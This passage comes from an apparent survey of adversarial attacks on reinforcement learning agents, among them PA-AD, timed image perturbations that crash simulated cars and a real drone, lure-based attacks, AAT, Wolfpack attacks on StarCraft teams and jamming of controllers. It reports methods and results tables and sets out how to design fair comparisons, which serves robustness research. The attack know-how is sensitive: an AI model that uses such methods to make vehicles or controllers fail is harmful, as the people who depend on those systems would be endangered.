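Other researchers trained adversaries to do as much long-term damage as possible without limiting the attack steps. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) traces this approach to Zhang and colleagues, who showed in 2020 that finding the optimal adversary amounts to finding the best policy in a new decision process. The adversary receives the true observation, outputs a perturbed one within the bound, and collects the negative of the victim's reward. The victim's network is part of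 the environment. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues trained such an adversary, and it harmed simulated robots in MuJoCo significantly more than earlier attacks did.

The adversary's output is as large as the victim's observation. For a robot, this may be a few dozen joint angles and speeds, but for an Atari game it is a stack of images. An adversary trained with reinforcement learning would have to discover by trial and error which of the many thousands of pixels to change, and Sun, Zheng and colleagues consider this computationally intractable.

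The PA-AD (policy adversarial actor director) attack uses the fact that a perturbation affects the victim only by changing its action probabilities. An Atari agent has at most 18 actions, so one part of PA-AD can first choose how their probabilities should change, and a separate part can then look for an image that changes them that way.

1. The director, a network trained by reinforcement learning, receives the true state and proposes a direction in which to shift the victim's action probabilities.
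2. The actor, which isn't trained, uses the gradient of the victim's network to find a perturbation within $\varepsilon$ that shifts them as far as possible in this direction.
3. The victim acts on the perturbed observation, and the director receives the negative of the victim's reward.

Suppose the victim gives "up", "stay" and "down" probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the director proposes shifting probability from "up" to "down". If one perturbation leads to 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 and another to 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, the actor picks the second because it shifts more. A DQN victim puts all its probability on one action, so the director in effect picks a target action.

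If the attacker shifts the victim's action probabilities in one state along a fixed direction, the expected return keeps falling, keeps rising or stays the same. A harmful shift therefore does the most harm when it is as large as possible, so the actor can always push as far as it can. Sun, Zheng and colleagues prove that some optimal attack always lies on the outer boundary of the shifts the attacker can make, so the director only has to learn the direction. Searching over all directions in the images would give no such guarantee.

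They call PA-AD theoretically optimal, meaning that the best solution to its training problem is an optimal attack. Training isn't guaranteed to find that solution, and the actor's gradient search may also miss the best perturbation. PA-AD's training problem is smaller, but PA-AD needs the victim's weights, while the adversary of Zhang and colleagues can learn from the victim's behaviour alone. Neither needs to know the environment's rules beforehand.

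Sun, Zheng and colleagues report that PA-AD did more harm than earlier attacks across their Atari and MuJoCo tasks. But both adversaries have the same bound $\varepsilon$ at every time step. They can leave an observation unchanged, but they gain nothing by doing so unless a perturbation would help the victim. To turn PA-AD into a joint selection method, an attacker would add the count $k$ to the director's input and "no attack" to its output.

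### Attacking when the perturbation is likely to work

Yoon, Jafarnejadsani and Voulgaris (2022), in *Learning When to Use Adaptive Adversarial Image Perturbations against Autonomous Vehicles*, divided the work in a similar way and added a decision about when to attack. Their victim is a car or drone rather than a reinforcement learning agent. It follows a target using YOLOv5, a neural network that draws boxes around the objects in a camera image, and steers to keep the target's box in the middle of the picture. The attacker tries to lead the vehicle astray with a false box.

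The attack has three learned parts.

- A policy trained by reinforcement learning chooses the position and size of the false box. Its reward depends on the task, for example the distance between the vehicle and its target.
- A generator network turns the camera image and the chosen box into a perturbation, which should make YOLOv5 find the false box and no other. The generator's loss measures how badly it fails.
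- A decision rule compares two predictions of this loss, one for the chosen box and one averaged over all possible boxes in the same situation. The attacker perturbs the image if the prediction for the chosen box is lower. (The printed algorithm has this comparison the wrong way round.)

The attack uses reinforcement learning to choose what to fake, but it decides when to attack by separately predicting whether the fake will succeed. It neither limits the number of attack steps nor penalizes them.

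The table compares the timed attack with the same attack applied at every step. Each collision rate is calculated from 50 episodes, the last ten from each of five training runs.

| Task | Collisions, every step | Collisions, timed | Steps attacked, timed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone flying to a car | 76% | 52% | 55% |
| Driving among cars and trucks | 36% | 20% | 43% |
| Following a car | 74% | 76% | 73% |
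| Following a car in traffic | 2% | 10% | 50% |

In the first two tasks, the attacker caused considerably fewer collisions when it skipped about half the steps. In the third, skipping steps did not reduce collisions, but the attacker still perturbed almost three quarters of the images. In the fourth, the policy was rewarded for making the vehicle fall more than 50 metres behind, so collisions are the wrong measure. Its average reward at the end of an episode was 9.3 when it chose when to perturb, 9.9 when it did not, and 3.7 when there was no attack.

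We would expect modest savings from this rule because it compares the chosen box with other boxes at the same moment, so it doesn't reserve attacks for moments when a false box would do more harm. The preference gap has the opposite fault, since it measures how harmful a mistake would be but not whether the attacker can cause it.

The generator's speed is more impressive. Optimising a perturbation for each image took about a second, even with only 20 iterations, which is too slow for a moving vehicle. With the generator, Yoon and colleagues could train the attack live against a small real drone tracking a bottle, and the drone crashed after ten minutes.

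### A switch and a lure

The antagonist attack of 2020 trained one network to output both a switch (attack or not) and a target action. The later decoupled adversarial policy of Mo and colleagues splits these choices between a switch policy and a lure policy. According to *Less is More* (Fan, Lei and colleagues, 2024), the attacker then produces the perturbation by looking up the one she needs in a prepared database of universal perturbations, each of which works on many observations. These perturbations make the victim choose the lure action with 100% probability. The adversary's reward is the negative of the victim's.

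If every lure works, the method fully combines the choice of when to perturb with the choice of how. The attacker can force any action in any state, so the choice of pixels doesn't affect the outcome, and the adversary only has to learn when to attack and which action to force. Against a victim trained to resist perturbations, the attacker could not produce some lures, and the database would have gaps at the states that matter.

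If an adversary uses up its attack steps early in a long training episode, its later actions have no effect, and it learns nothing from most of the recorded time steps. Mo and colleagues clipped and padded the recorded episodes to reduce this problem.

Fan and colleagues wanted a similar attack for self-driving cars. A database is hard to build for driving because a car's acceleration can take any value in a range, unlike the few buttons on a game controller, and the traffic around the car varies endlessly. So they went back to computing a new perturbation at each attack step. They started from almost the same mixed integer problem as Lin and colleagues, with a perturbation bound, and turned it into a decision process for an adversary trained with PPO.

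1. The adversary receives the victim's observation, the action the victim would normally take and the number of attack steps left.
2. It outputs a switch value between −1 and 1 and a lure action. If the switch value is below 0, the victim receives its true observation.
3. Otherwise FGSM or PGD computes a perturbation within $\varepsilon$ that pushes the victim towards the lure action, and the count goes down by one.
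4. The adversary receives a reward of 1 if the victim's car collides and 0 if it doesn't.

The count is the $k$ of the recursion, which the antagonist's input lacked. The adversary learns the switch and the lure action together, from what the victim does after the FGSM or PGD perturbation. It can therefore avoid moments when the perturbation fails, but it cannot influence how FGSM and PGD search. Fan and colleagues call the attack black-box, but both methods need gradients, so an attacker without the victim's weights would have to compute those gradients on a substitute model.

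### Left turns with three attacks

Each victim drives a simulated car that turns left across traffic at a junction without signals. The victim controls only the car's acceleration and observes the car's motion and the six nearest vehicles. An episode has at most 30 time steps. Fan and colleagues trained victims with PPO, SAC and TD3, which are standard algorithms for continuous actions, and with FNI-RL, a method designed for safe driving. They tested each attack in 100 episodes.

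The table shows the results with FGSM. For comparison, the every-step adversary trains the same way but perturbs every observation, and the random attack pushes the victim towards a random acceleration at every step.

| Victim | Collisions without attack | Learned timing: collisions | Learned timing: average attack steps | Every-step adversary: collisions | Random attack: collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
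| PPO | 10% | 96% | 2.5 | 98% | 46% |
| SAC | 0% | 88% | 2.7 | 94% | 47% |
| TD3 | 20% | 94% | 2.0 | 100% | 76% |
| FNI-RL | 2% | 94% | 2.8 | 100% | 49% |

With PGD, the attack with learned timing caused collisions in 89% to 98% of episodes, using 2.1 to 3.4 attack steps on average. It was nearly as effective as perturbing every observation until the crash, which took 17 to 20 steps with FGSM. The safe driving method offered no visible protection.

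In their abstract, Fan and colleagues report a collision rate of over 90% "within three attacks in most cases", but three is an average, and the adversary was allowed more. They also tested different limits, and with a strict limit of three or four attack steps, the collision rate was above 70% in most cases. They attribute the difference to failed perturbations, after which the adversary needs another attempt. The lower figure is the one to compare with other attacks under a step limit.

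Raising the limit didn't make the adversary use many more attack steps. For the FNI-RL victim, separately trained adversaries with limits from 5 to 10 all used between 2.6 and 3.6 on average, while the collision rate rose from 86% to 94%. One reason is that a collision ends the episode, and the training method may be another. The algorithm as printed ends a training episode as soon as the adversary has used its last attack step, so the adversary gets no reward for a collision that happens two steps later and has an incentive to keep one attack step in reserve.

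The choice of the adversary's reward also mattered. The victim earns reward for driving fast and loses a point for a collision, so an adversary trained to lower the victim's return might just slow the car down. The return can therefore be a misleading measure of how many collisions an attack causes. Against the PPO victim, the random attack lowered the return from 25.7 to 16.9, almost as far as the 15.7 reached by the attack with learned timing, but it caused fewer than half as many collisions.

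To find out how much the fixed perturbation method limits the attack, Fan and colleagues trained another adversary that sets the car's acceleration directly, so that every attack step succeeds. It caused collisions in 94% to 100% of episodes, so close to the results with FGSM and PGD that a better way of computing perturbations could hardly have improved the attack. A better method might improve it in a task with image observations or a more robust victim.

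The amount of traffic made a bigger difference. The collision rate fell to between 64% and 84% when cars arrived less often, and was between 88% and 98% when they arrived more often. The adversary that controls the acceleration directly also did worse in light traffic, since there may be no other car to hit.

Fan and colleagues also report that their attack is at least 130% more efficient than the every-step adversary. They define efficiency as the collision rate times $e^{-0.05\,n}$, where $n$ is the average number of attack steps. The size of the improvement depends on the constant 0.05, so the collision rates and attack steps themselves are more informative. For the PPO victim with FGSM, the improvement is about 107%, but it would be 14% with a constant of 0.01.

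The experiments didn't include a threshold rule or a greedy attack on the same victims. A left turn has only a few seconds in which a wrong acceleration leads to a crash, and a simple rule might find those seconds too. The results also don't separate the benefit of including the count from the benefit of the other changes to the antagonist's design.

### Learning perturbations from recorded attacks

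He and colleagues' 2026 attack, the Advantage-based Adversarial Transformer (AAT), instead perturbs every observation, within an ℓ2 bound, and has no step limit or switch. It trains a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to read the recent history of the game and output the next perturbation directly.

The attacker trains it on recorded attacks rather than by trial and error.

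1. She attacks the victim with a simple method such as FGSM or random noise, and records the states, perturbations, actions and rewards.
2. She trains two networks on these records to estimate the perturbation advantage $A$, that is, how much more a perturbation harms the victim's future return than is usual in that state.
3. She shrinks extreme estimates with the formula $\tilde{A} = A/(1+\lambda|A|)$. With $\lambda = 1$, advantages of 0.1 and 10 become 0.09 and 0.91, so a wild overestimate in an unfamiliar state can't dominate.
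4. She trains the transformer to reproduce the recorded perturbations' effects, given the history and the advantage of each perturbation.
5. During the attack, another network predicts the highest advantage available in the current state, and the transformer produces a perturbation to match it.

The advantage lets the attacker combine the parts of different recordings that worked. If one recorded attack worked well at the start of a game and another at the end, the transformer can learn from both, even though neither worked well throughout. It reads the history through three windows of 5, 10 and 20 time steps, so it can react to the last few frames and still follow a longer plan.

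Step 4 also penalises the ℓ2 length of each perturbation. In principle, such a penalty can favour leaving some observations unperturbed, as the ℓ1 budget over time does. AAT uses the penalty to keep perturbations small, and does not count or limit the attack steps.

The results in Breakout are strong. The table shows average scores over ten runs, where a lower score means a more harmful attack. In the black-box tests, every attack computes its perturbations on a substitute agent.

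| Attack | DQN, white-box | PPO, white-box | DQN, black-box | PPO, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 356 | 427 | 356 | 427 |
| FGSM at every step | 34 | 41 | 118 | 130 |
| PA-AD | 46 | 66 | 98 | 100 |
| AAT | 7 | 7 | 28 | 20 |

In the football simulator, FGSM and the timed attacks mostly made the player lose the ball. AAT often made the player pass it to an opponent, which led to more goals against the victim's team.

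PA-AD harmed both white-box victims less than plain FGSM did here, although its best solution should be at least as harmful as any attack within the same bound. Either its training did not reach that solution or the attacks were not equally well tuned. He and colleagues attribute this to PA-AD ignoring earlier perturbations. But if the current state contains everything relevant to the future, the best perturbation depends only on that state. Knowing the history can still help when the attacker sees only part of the state or when the victim remembers earlier images. It may also make training easier.

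AAT depends heavily on the quality of the recorded attacks it learns from. He and colleagues trained it on three sets of 20,000 recorded episodes, sorted by how much the recorded attack had lowered the victim's return. In Seaquest, a DQN victim that scored 2,385 without an attack scored 360 when the recordings showed reductions of more than 80%, and 367 when they showed 50% to 80%. When AAT was trained on random attacks that had achieved less than 50%, the victim scored 2,326. Two of the other victims scored higher under this attack than without one. The transformer can improve on mediocre attacks, but the attacker needs a fairly good one to start with.

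### What training costs and what it gains

Once trained, an adversary can be very fast. He and colleagues measured 1.5 to 2.6 milliseconds per perturbation for AAT and 4.3 to 9.6 for FGSM, because AAT's transformer needs only a forward pass. Training the adversary requires simulation beforehand. The driving task needed little, since the adversary trained for 12,000 time steps, or at least 400 episodes, as many as the victim itself. AAT, however, trains on 20,000 recordings. If each were as long as a Pong game of 1,250 time steps, 25 million time steps would have to be simulated under attack before training could begin. A greedy gradient attack needs neither recordings nor training if the victim comes with action values.

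A trained adversary is also fitted to one victim, because the victim is part of the environment it learned in. When a developer retrains her agent, the old adversary may miss the new weaknesses, and its failure would be little evidence that the new agent is robust. This is a bigger problem when she uses the attack to train a more robust agent, because the victim then keeps changing. Zhang and colleagues dealt with this by training the agent and the adversary alternately, which adds the computation for training the adversary to every round.

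AAT can also work against an agent it wasn't trained on. In the Breakout tests, perturbations learned on a substitute agent lowered the DQN victim's score from 356 to 28. That is four times the score under the white-box attack, but still lower than the score under FGSM with full access to the victim.

How much a trained adversary improves on a simpler attack depends largely on the victim. FGSM applied at every step cuts an ordinary Breakout agent's score by about 90%, so a trained adversary can do little more damage. The difference is much larger against agents that have had adversarial training. He and colleagues attacked one such agent, a DQN that scored 17.9 in Pong without an attack. FGSM lowered its score only to 16.1, while PA-AD lowered it to −4.7 and AAT to −10.2. Across three defences and four kinds of victim in Pong, AAT did the most harm in eight of twelve cases, and PA-AD or another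 trained adversary did the most in the other four.

Planning accounts for only part of this gap. FGSM is designed to change the victim's action, regardless of how much return is lost, so a greedy attack designed to reduce return might close some of the gap. All these attacks also perturb every step. An adversary limited to a few attack steps has a harder learning problem because most of its decisions are to do nothing.

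An adversary's training can also fail without any obvious sign. Against the SAC driver with PGD, the every-step adversary of Fan and colleagues caused collisions in 79% of episodes, while the one with a step limit caused them in 98%. The every-step adversary could have matched this by choosing the driver's normal action as the lure at most steps, so its training must have missed a better attack. A developer who tested her agent against only that adversary would have thought the agent safer than it was. Developers can guard against this by training several adversaries from different random starts, also running a greedy attack, and judging the agent by whichever attack does the most harm.

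## What experiments show about attack success

Most of the attacks described so far changed the timing rule and the perturbation method together, and often the victim as well, so their success rates don't show how much an attacker gains by choosing steps and perturbations jointly. Measuring that gain requires changing one choice at a time. A developer who only wants to know how badly her agent can fail can run several attacks and keep the worst result, but this doesn't tell her why one attack did more harm than another.

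### What a fair comparison holds equal

When she compares two attacks, she should keep six things the same:

- The victim, meaning the same trained weights. Two agents from the same training algorithm can differ in robustness.
- The perturbation bound, in the same norm.
- The number of attack steps actually used. If the victim is a team of agents, the number of agents attacked at each step matters too.
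- The attacker's access to weights, action values and a simulator that she can rewind.
- The computation, including any training and any search for a good threshold.
- The measure of success, such as lost return, crashes or lost games.

If an attack perturbs five consecutive steps, its random control should also perturb five consecutive steps, starting at a random time. Perturbing five scattered steps would change both when the attack happens and how long the victim has to recover between perturbations, so the comparison could not separate the two effects.

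### Four runs that separate timing from perturbation

With these things fixed, four runs are enough to separate the two choices. The experimenter attacks random steps and chosen steps, each with a standard perturbation such as FGSM and with one optimised for damage. The earlier example with three states can illustrate this. Suppose the perturbations do the following damage there (the numbers are again invented):

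| State | Standard perturbation | Optimised perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 3 |

With one attack step, attacking a random state does 1 damage on average with the standard perturbation and 2.33 with the optimised one. Attacking the best state for each perturbation raises the damage to 2 and 4, so good timing adds 1 with the standard perturbation and 1.67 with the optimised one. The difference of 0.67 is the interaction, which is how much more damage improving both choices adds than the sum of the two separate improvements.

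A positive interaction doesn't prove that joint selection is better than separate selection, because good timing can add more damage when the perturbation is strong, even if the attacker chose the steps without considering that perturbation. Comparing the two requires a fifth run, which applies the optimised perturbation at steps chosen without considering it. In the example, an attacker who uses the preference gap attacks A and does 0 damage. One who chooses the state by testing the standard perturbation attacks C and does 3. One who selects the state and perturbation jointly attacks B and does 4.

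The interaction can also be negative. Mladenovic and colleagues' classifier experiment uses the four-run design, with FGSM as the standard perturbation and PGD as the stronger one. The interaction was −15, −28 and −55 percentage points on their three image sets, because choosing which inputs to attack helped FGSM far more than PGD.

### The same number of frames at different times

*ARB4WM* (June 2026), a benchmark for agents with world models, comes close to the four-run design. It attacks four variants of Dreamer, which works from images and carries an internal state from frame to frame. In the timing tests, the agents performed four simulated control tasks while the attacker perturbed all frames, half the episode, or every second, fourth or sixth frame. Because these schedules were fixed in advance, the tests show how much timing matters, but not how well an attacker could choose it.

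Each perturbation was either random noise or came from one of five gradient attacks. These attacks change the action distribution, make it more random, lower the predicted value, shift the internal state, or make the new observation differ from the world model's prediction. The score, which has a maximum of 1, averages performance over ℓ∞ bounds from 0 to 0.12. Because a bound of 0 means no attack, even a very strong attack can't reduce the score to 0. The table gives results for two of the variants, with the five gradient attacks averaged.

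| Frames perturbed | R2-Dreamer, noise | R2-Dreamer, attacks | Dreamer-InfoNCE, noise | Dreamer-InfoNCE, attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.912 | 0.515 | 0.872 | 0.440 |
| First half | 0.935 | 0.712 | 0.903 | 0.637 |
| Second half | 0.936 | 0.782 | 0.926 | 0.765 |
| Every second | 0.922 | 0.740 | 0.913 | 0.694 |
| Every fourth | 0.954 | 0.934 | 0.953 | 0.900 |
| Every sixth | 0.962 | 0.953 | 0.954 | 0.928 |

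Three of these schedules perturb half the frames, so the differences between them are due to timing. For R2-Dreamer, moving the attack from the second half to the first lowered the score by 0.070 with gradient attacks and by 0.001 with noise, so timing mattered almost only for gradient attacks. Replacing noise with gradient attacks in the first half lowered the score by 0.223, about three times as much as moving the gradient attack did. For Dreamer-InfoNCE, the choice of perturbation mattered about twice as much as the choice of half.

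The benchmark's analysis suggests that early attacks may do more harm because they corrupt the agent's internal state before it has settled into the task. Early attacks also leave more of the episode in which the agent can lose reward, which would be true even for an agent without memory.

Thinly spread perturbations did little harm. Measured against noise on the same schedule, attacking every second frame did about half as much harm as attacking every frame, and attacking every fourth frame did only 5% as much for R2-Dreamer and 12% for Dreamer-InfoNCE. The clean frames in between apparently correct the agent's internal state before errors build up. This agrees with Kos and Song's finding that FGSM lost most of its effect when applied to only every tenth frame of Pong, but it doesn't rule out that attacking a few well-chosen frames would do great harm.

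When every frame was attacked across the benchmark's 20 tasks, lowering the predicted value was the most damaging of the five objectives in 32 of 80 agent-task combinations. Zhang and colleagues had found that such attacks typically don't work very well, so the best objective for optimising a perturbation depends on the victim. Dreamer is probably more vulnerable to this attack because it computes its actions and value estimates from the same internal state, so a perturbation that distorts one tends to distort the other.

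### Timing without a perturbation to choose

In the jamming experiments, the attacker chooses only when to block a controller's commands. While she blocks them, the last command received stays in effect. Besides the conventional controllers described earlier, *Inverting Self-Triggered Control* (September 2026) attacks nine controllers trained by reinforcement learning, three for each task. These controllers choose both the command and how long to wait before sending the next one. A weight of 1, 6 or 14 in the training reward sets how strongly the reward favours long waits.

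The greedy attacker jams for as long as it can whenever it predicts that the system will become less stable one time step ahead, which in practice means almost continuously. The periodic attacker alternates fixed bursts and pauses regardless of the system's state. The learned adversary is a DQN agent that picks the length of each burst and is rewarded for destabilising the system and penalised for jamming. All three crashed these nine controllers in every episode, so the table compares average seconds of jamming per crash.

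| Task | Weight on long waits | Periodic | Greedy | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1 | 1.55 | 1.04 | 1.06 |
| Pendulum | 6 | 1.99 | 1.08 | 1.12 |
| Pendulum | 14 | 2.57 | 1.05 | 1.13 |
| CartPole | 1 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| CartPole | 6 | 0.34 | 0.86 | 0.32 |
| CartPole | 14 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| Quadrotor | 1 | 0.60 | 1.56 | 1.07 |
| Quadrotor | 6 | 0.64 | 1.85 | 1.24 |
| Quadrotor | 14 | 0.92 | 1.83 | 0.65 |

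On the pendulum, planning gained nothing over the greedy rule. On CartPole, the learned schedule needed 39% to 63% less jamming. The middle controller is a poor test, though, because it drops the pole in 31% of episodes even without an attack. In one episode against the controller with weight 14, the learned adversary waited about 0.24 seconds while the pole drifted, then jammed continuously until the crash at 0.56 seconds. The greedy attacker crashed the same controller at 0.64 seconds but jammed the whole time, so it used about twice as much jamming.

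The learned schedule also beat the greedy one on all three quadrotor controllers, but blind periodic bursts did far better than both on two of them. The learned adversary could have produced similar bursts, so its training must have missed a better schedule. Comparing it only with the greedy schedule would have hidden this failure. The learned adversary's results on those two controllers also varied widely across three training runs, with standard deviations of 0.87 and 0.75 seconds. The paper attributes the failure to a reward that encourages constant jamming near the balanced position, and notes that the periodic bursts happened to align with the controllers' update times.

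The adversaries didn't need precise measurements to time their attacks well. Against the quadrotor controller with weight 14, adversaries trained with noisy observations or without speed readings needed 0.47 to 0.68 seconds of jamming per crash. The greedy attacker needed at least 1.75 seconds under the same conditions.

### How many steps it takes to defeat a team

When attacking a team of agents, the attacker must also choose which agents to attack. The Search for Key steps and Key agents Attack from *Optimized Adversarial Tactics for Disrupting Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for one block of $m$ consecutive time steps. The attacker changes the agents' actions directly, so she doesn't have to fool any network.

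1. She trains a network on recorded play to predict the next state from the current state and the team's actions.
2. From the initial state she predicts a whole undisturbed game and scores its final state. In battles from the strategy game StarCraft II, the score is the team's surviving units minus the enemy's.
3. For each possible starting time she predicts the game again, with every agent taking its lowest-valued action for $m$ steps and playing normally otherwise.
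4. She picks the starting time that changes the final score the most.
5. She then tests each agent alone in this block, ranks the agents by the effect, and can limit the real attack to the highest-ranked ones.

This search accounts for an attack's consequences up to the end of the game. Restricting the attack to one block of consecutive steps keeps the search manageable, because a game of 60 time steps has at most 60 starting times for a block but about 5.5 million sets of five steps. The restriction also means the search can't find a pair of distant steps like those on the mountain road.

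The attack targeted a five-agent StarCraft team that normally won about 98% of its games. The team was trained with QMIX, which combines the agents' individual action values into one estimate for the team. Attacking all five agents for three steps cut the win rate to about 50%, five steps cut it to about 10%, and seven cut it to almost 0. Three steps are about 5% of a game and seven are at most 15%, but attacking five agents for seven steps can still alter 35 actions.

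Counting altered actions instead of time steps changes which attack looks most efficient. In another test, attacking about 20% of the agents for 24% of the time steps, which alters about 4.8% of all the agents' actions, left a win rate of about 3%. On the five-agent map, the attack on the whole team altered 13.7% of actions and brought the win rate to 0. The two results may come from different maps, but they show why a limit on attacks against a team should account for the share of agents attacked as well as the number of steps.

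The strategically-timed attack, adapted to teams, had to alter 21.7% of the actions to bring the win rate to 0 on that map, about 1.6 times as many as the planned block. Two random baselines, one forcing random actions and the other forcing each attacked agent's lowest-valued action, did even worse. These baselines and the planned attack approximate three of the four runs, leaving out only chosen steps with random actions. But the baselines also picked agents at random, so their weaker results aren't due to timing alone.

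### Planned and random starting times

*Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports a cleaner test of timing on StarCraft teams. The attacker forces one randomly chosen agent to take the action that most lowers the team's estimated value. For the next three steps, the attacker does the same to the agents most likely to help the first one. To find them, the attacker calculates how each agent's action values would shift if training corrected for the first attack, and picks the agents whose action preferences would change the most.

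She plans the starting time with a transformer that predicts the next states under attack. For each of the next 20 possible starting times, she adds up the team value lost over the four attacked steps, $\sum_l \Delta Q_l$. Apart from discounting, this sum follows the earlier identity for total damage, because she measures each loss in the state that the attacked team is predicted to reach. A softmax with temperature 0.5 turns the 20 sums into probabilities. If the sums are all equal, she starts now with probability 5%. If starting now would reduce the team's value by 1 point more than each later start would, the probability rises to 28%.

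Lee and colleagues replaced the planned starting times with random ones while keeping the number of attacks and the method of choosing agents. Planned starting times did more harm to ordinary QMIX teams on both maps used for this test. Planned attacks on the likely helpers also did more harm than planned attacks on the nearest agents. Randomizing both the starting times and the follow-up agents made the attack weaker than the full version. These runs show that the choice of times and the choice of agents each contributed, but they don't measure how the two choices interact because no run combined planned times with random agents.

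Choosing the first agent greedily, by the largest immediate loss of team value, made the attack at most slightly stronger. The immediate loss alone was apparently a poor predictor of the whole sequence's effect.

The comparison with rival attacks is harder to interpret because the Wolfpack attack can alter more actions. Across six maps, ordinary teams won an average of 39.4% of their games under the Wolfpack attack and 69.6% under an evolved population of attackers that target one agent at a time. Both attacks had the same number of attack steps, but on a map with eight agents, one Wolfpack attack alters up to ten actions in four steps, while a single-agent attack alters four.

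On two small maps, the Wolfpack attack alters one agent per step, as the evolved attackers do, and the results were mixed. On one map, the win rate was 31.0% under Wolfpack and 66.5% under the evolved attackers. On the other, it was 84.4% under Wolfpack and 72.4% under the evolved attackers. Wolfpack's overall lead is therefore probably due partly to attacking more agents.

### Gradients that pick the victim, the message and the moment

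An attacker who can force any action never meets a state where the perturbation fails, so experiments with forced actions can't test the main weakness of the preference gap. Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026), in *Finding the Weakest Link*, studied an attack that can fail in this way. The attacker adds perturbations, bounded in the ℓ2 norm, to messages that one agent in a team receives from the others. She knows the agents' weights, and she scores the message from agent $j$ to agent $i$ by

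$$P(o_i, j) = \sum_k |J_m(o_i,j)_k| ,$$

where $o_i$ is what agent $i$ observes, including its messages, and $J_m(o_i,j)$ is the gradient of the attack's loss with respect to the numbers in that message. One score then settles three choices:

1. For each agent, she selects the $k$ messages with the highest scores.
2. She attacks the agent whose selected messages have the largest total.
3. She attacks only at time steps where this total exceeds a threshold $\phi$. Standen and colleagues call this the tempo of the attack.

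This is close to the greedy gradient attack described earlier, with two differences that may weaken it. The score sums the magnitudes of the gradient's entries, which suits an ℓ∞ bound, but the perturbations have an ℓ2 bound. In the earlier three-pixel example, this mismatch reversed the order of two states. The score also measures how sensitive the loss is, rather than how much return the team would lose.

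Standen and colleagues tried to account for lost return with two new loss functions. One targets the worst action, and the other raises the probability of every inferior action in proportion to how much worse it is than the best. For actions worth 0.60, 0.40 and −0.90, the second loss gives weights of 0, 0.12 and 0.88. Dividing all three values by ten would leave these weights unchanged, so, as with Wang's policy attack, they can't be used to identify which time steps matter most.

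The attack did the most harm in half of the thirty scenarios tested, and in those it improved on the baseline attacks by 42% on average. It tended to do better in more complex environments, at higher attack rates, and against teams that shared their full observations. In the other fifteen scenarios, other attacks were better, so the average advantage over all thirty must be smaller than 42%.

Coming first in fifteen of thirty scenarios is still a good result against baselines with six other timing rules. But the published summary doesn't report a separate test of the tempo. It reports that ranking the messages did at least as well as choosing them randomly in all or almost all cases, and that at least one of the new loss functions beat the usual loss in most environments. The success could therefore come mainly from better messages and perturbations, and little from timing. Some teams scored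 higher under attack than without one, which Standen and colleagues take as a sign that the teams weren't well trained. A poorly trained team may rate a good action as the worst one.

### Timed attacks on victims trained to resist them

Choosing the timing and the perturbation together should help most against robust victims, where a wide preference gap can mislead the attacker. The Wolfpack experiments include teams trained to withstand attacks. The table shows average win rates (%) across the six maps.

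| How the team was trained | No attack | Random attack | Evolved attackers | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary QMIX | 98.7 | 78.6 | 69.6 | 39.4 |
| Under random attacks | 99.3 | 89.4 | 76.9 | 63.5 |
| With a penalty for reacting to small perturbations | 99.1 | 82.7 | 76.0 | 50.5 |
| Against evolved attackers | 97.0 | 87.8 | 87.5 | 59.1 |
| Against Wolfpack | 99.4 | 95.9 | 93.6 | 93.4 |

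Teams trained against the evolved attackers won 87.5% of their games under that attack, but only 59.1% under Wolfpack. Training against Wolfpack raised the win rate under Wolfpack to 93.4% and also gave the best protection against the other two attacks. The attackers came from separate training runs, so an adversary trained against the finished team might find weaknesses that these attackers did not.

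These results show that a short, planned attack can defeat a team that resists other attacks. They don't show how much the planning contributes, because Lee and colleagues compared planned and random starting times only on ordinary teams. Kumar and colleagues also tested their threshold attack on noise-defended agents without a control that attacked at random steps.

None of the experiments on world models, jamming, key steps, Wolfpack attacks or messages compares attacks at chosen steps with attacks at random steps on a victim trained to resist small changes to its observations. They also don't compare joint selection with selection by the preference gap using the same optimised observation perturbation for both. The experiments therefore don't test joint selection in the setting where the theoretical case for it is strongest.

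### Why success rates from different papers don't form a ranking

Ranking published attacks by their number of attack steps would be misleading, because experiments set different goals for the attack. Several groups have tested the strategically-timed attack, for example. It had to perturb 25% of the time steps in Lin and colleagues' experiments and between 4.5% and 20% in Sun and colleagues', and it altered 21.7% of the StarCraft team's actions. These figures describe the same basic rule, but it had to match an every-step attack in one experiment, do as much harm as a single forced turn in another, and make the team lose every battle in a third.

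The measures used for other attacks differ even more. The critical point attack uses two steps in Pong to cause one missed ball, the look-ahead attack limits total perturbation size instead of the number of steps, and the attack in *Less is More* succeeds if a car crashes within 30 time steps.

Attack results are hard to compare even as percentages. An attack that lowers a Pong score from 21 to 0 removes 100% of the score but only half of what the agent could lose, since the minimum is −21. Two measures of the same attack on the same victim can also differ widely. In a task where three agents have to cover three landmarks, the key-steps attack increased the agents' final distance from the landmarks by 84% and reduced their reward by 30%.

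Averages can also leave out failed attacks. Against the conventional pendulum controller, the periodic jammer caused a crash in only 3% of episodes. Its average jamming time per crash, 1.40 seconds, covers only those episodes and looks fairly similar to the learned adversary's 1.14 seconds.

Even on a single victim, one success rate at one step limit isn't enough to rank attacks. In the earlier example with three states, joint selection beats the preference gap with one or two attack steps, but there is no difference at $K = 3$. Experimenters should therefore measure the damage at several step limits.
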